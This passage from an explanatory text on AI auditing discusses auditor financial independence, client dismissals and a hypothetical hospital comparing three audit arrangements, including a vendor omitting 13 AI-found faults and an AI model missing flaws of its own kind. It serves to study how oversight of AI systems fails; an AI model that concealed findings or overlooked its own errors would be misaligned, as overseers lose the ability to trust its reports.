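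An auditor can publish the share of its revenue that comes from each vendor, including consulting fees and payments from the vendor's affiliates. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a listed company provides more than 15% of its auditor's fees for two consecutive years. Enron would not have exceeded that threshold, but it mattered far more to Andersen's Houston office than to the firm as a whole, so the figures also need to cover individual offices and lead auditors. They should also include benefits in kind, such as the $400,000 of free credits that METR used, which a table of fees would omit.

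Dismissals show how clients respond to serious findings. Suppose 8 of the 20 clients that received such findings changed auditors within a year (40%), compared with 9 of the 180 other clients (5%). Reporting serious faults is then losing the auditor clients, and it is reporting them anyway. If an auditor never loses a client after a bad report, its clients may tolerate bad news, or it may never write bad reports. The figures should count every departure, because clients can disguise a dismissal by letting a contract expire.

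Judging the independence of an audit team inside the vendor requires knowing who appoints its head and who can dismiss her. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an internal audit's value for accountability depends on the power and independence of the unit that conducts it.

### One hospital and three audits

Suppose a hospital is choosing a patient-records system. A laboratory that works for a group of hospitals plants 60 faults in a copy of the system. In each arrangement below, the same AI model finds 51 of the faults and misses the same nine. These numbers are invented.

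| Arrangement | Control | Technology | Records | Overall | Faults the hospital hears about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 38 of 60 |
| Same-vendor review | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 51 of 60 |
| Outside audit on the vendor's model | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 50 of 60 |

A tamper-evident log is most useful in the self-audit, where the AI vendor built the system and its own security team checked it. The hospital hears about 38 faults and can't tell whether the AI missed the other 22 or the vendor withheld some of them. The laboratory asks for the log, which shows that the AI found 51 faults, so the vendor left 13 out of its report.

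In the same-vendor review, a software company used the vendor's AI both to write the system and to check it. The company gives the hospital the complete results, so the main concern is whether the AI overlooks the kinds of mistake it makes. The laboratory collects 200 real flaws that the vendor's model introduced into earlier programs and 200 that a rival's model introduced. The vendor's AI misses 30 of its own and 14 of the rival's, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Its own flaws might be harder to find, so the laboratory has the rival's AI examine both sets as well. If the rival's AI misses about 14 in each set, a shared blind spot is the more likely explanation, and the software company should have the rival's AI check its code.

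In the outside audit, a separate firm examines the AI vendor's system using the vendor's model, and keeps signed logs that an outside witness can check. The firm reports nearly everything the AI finds, but the hospital should still ask how much of the firm's revenue comes from the vendor. The nine faults the AI misses are a bigger problem. The laboratory has another firm repeat the audit with a different vendor's model, which finds five of the nine. If the original firm had used both models, the hospital would have heard about 55 of the 60 faults.
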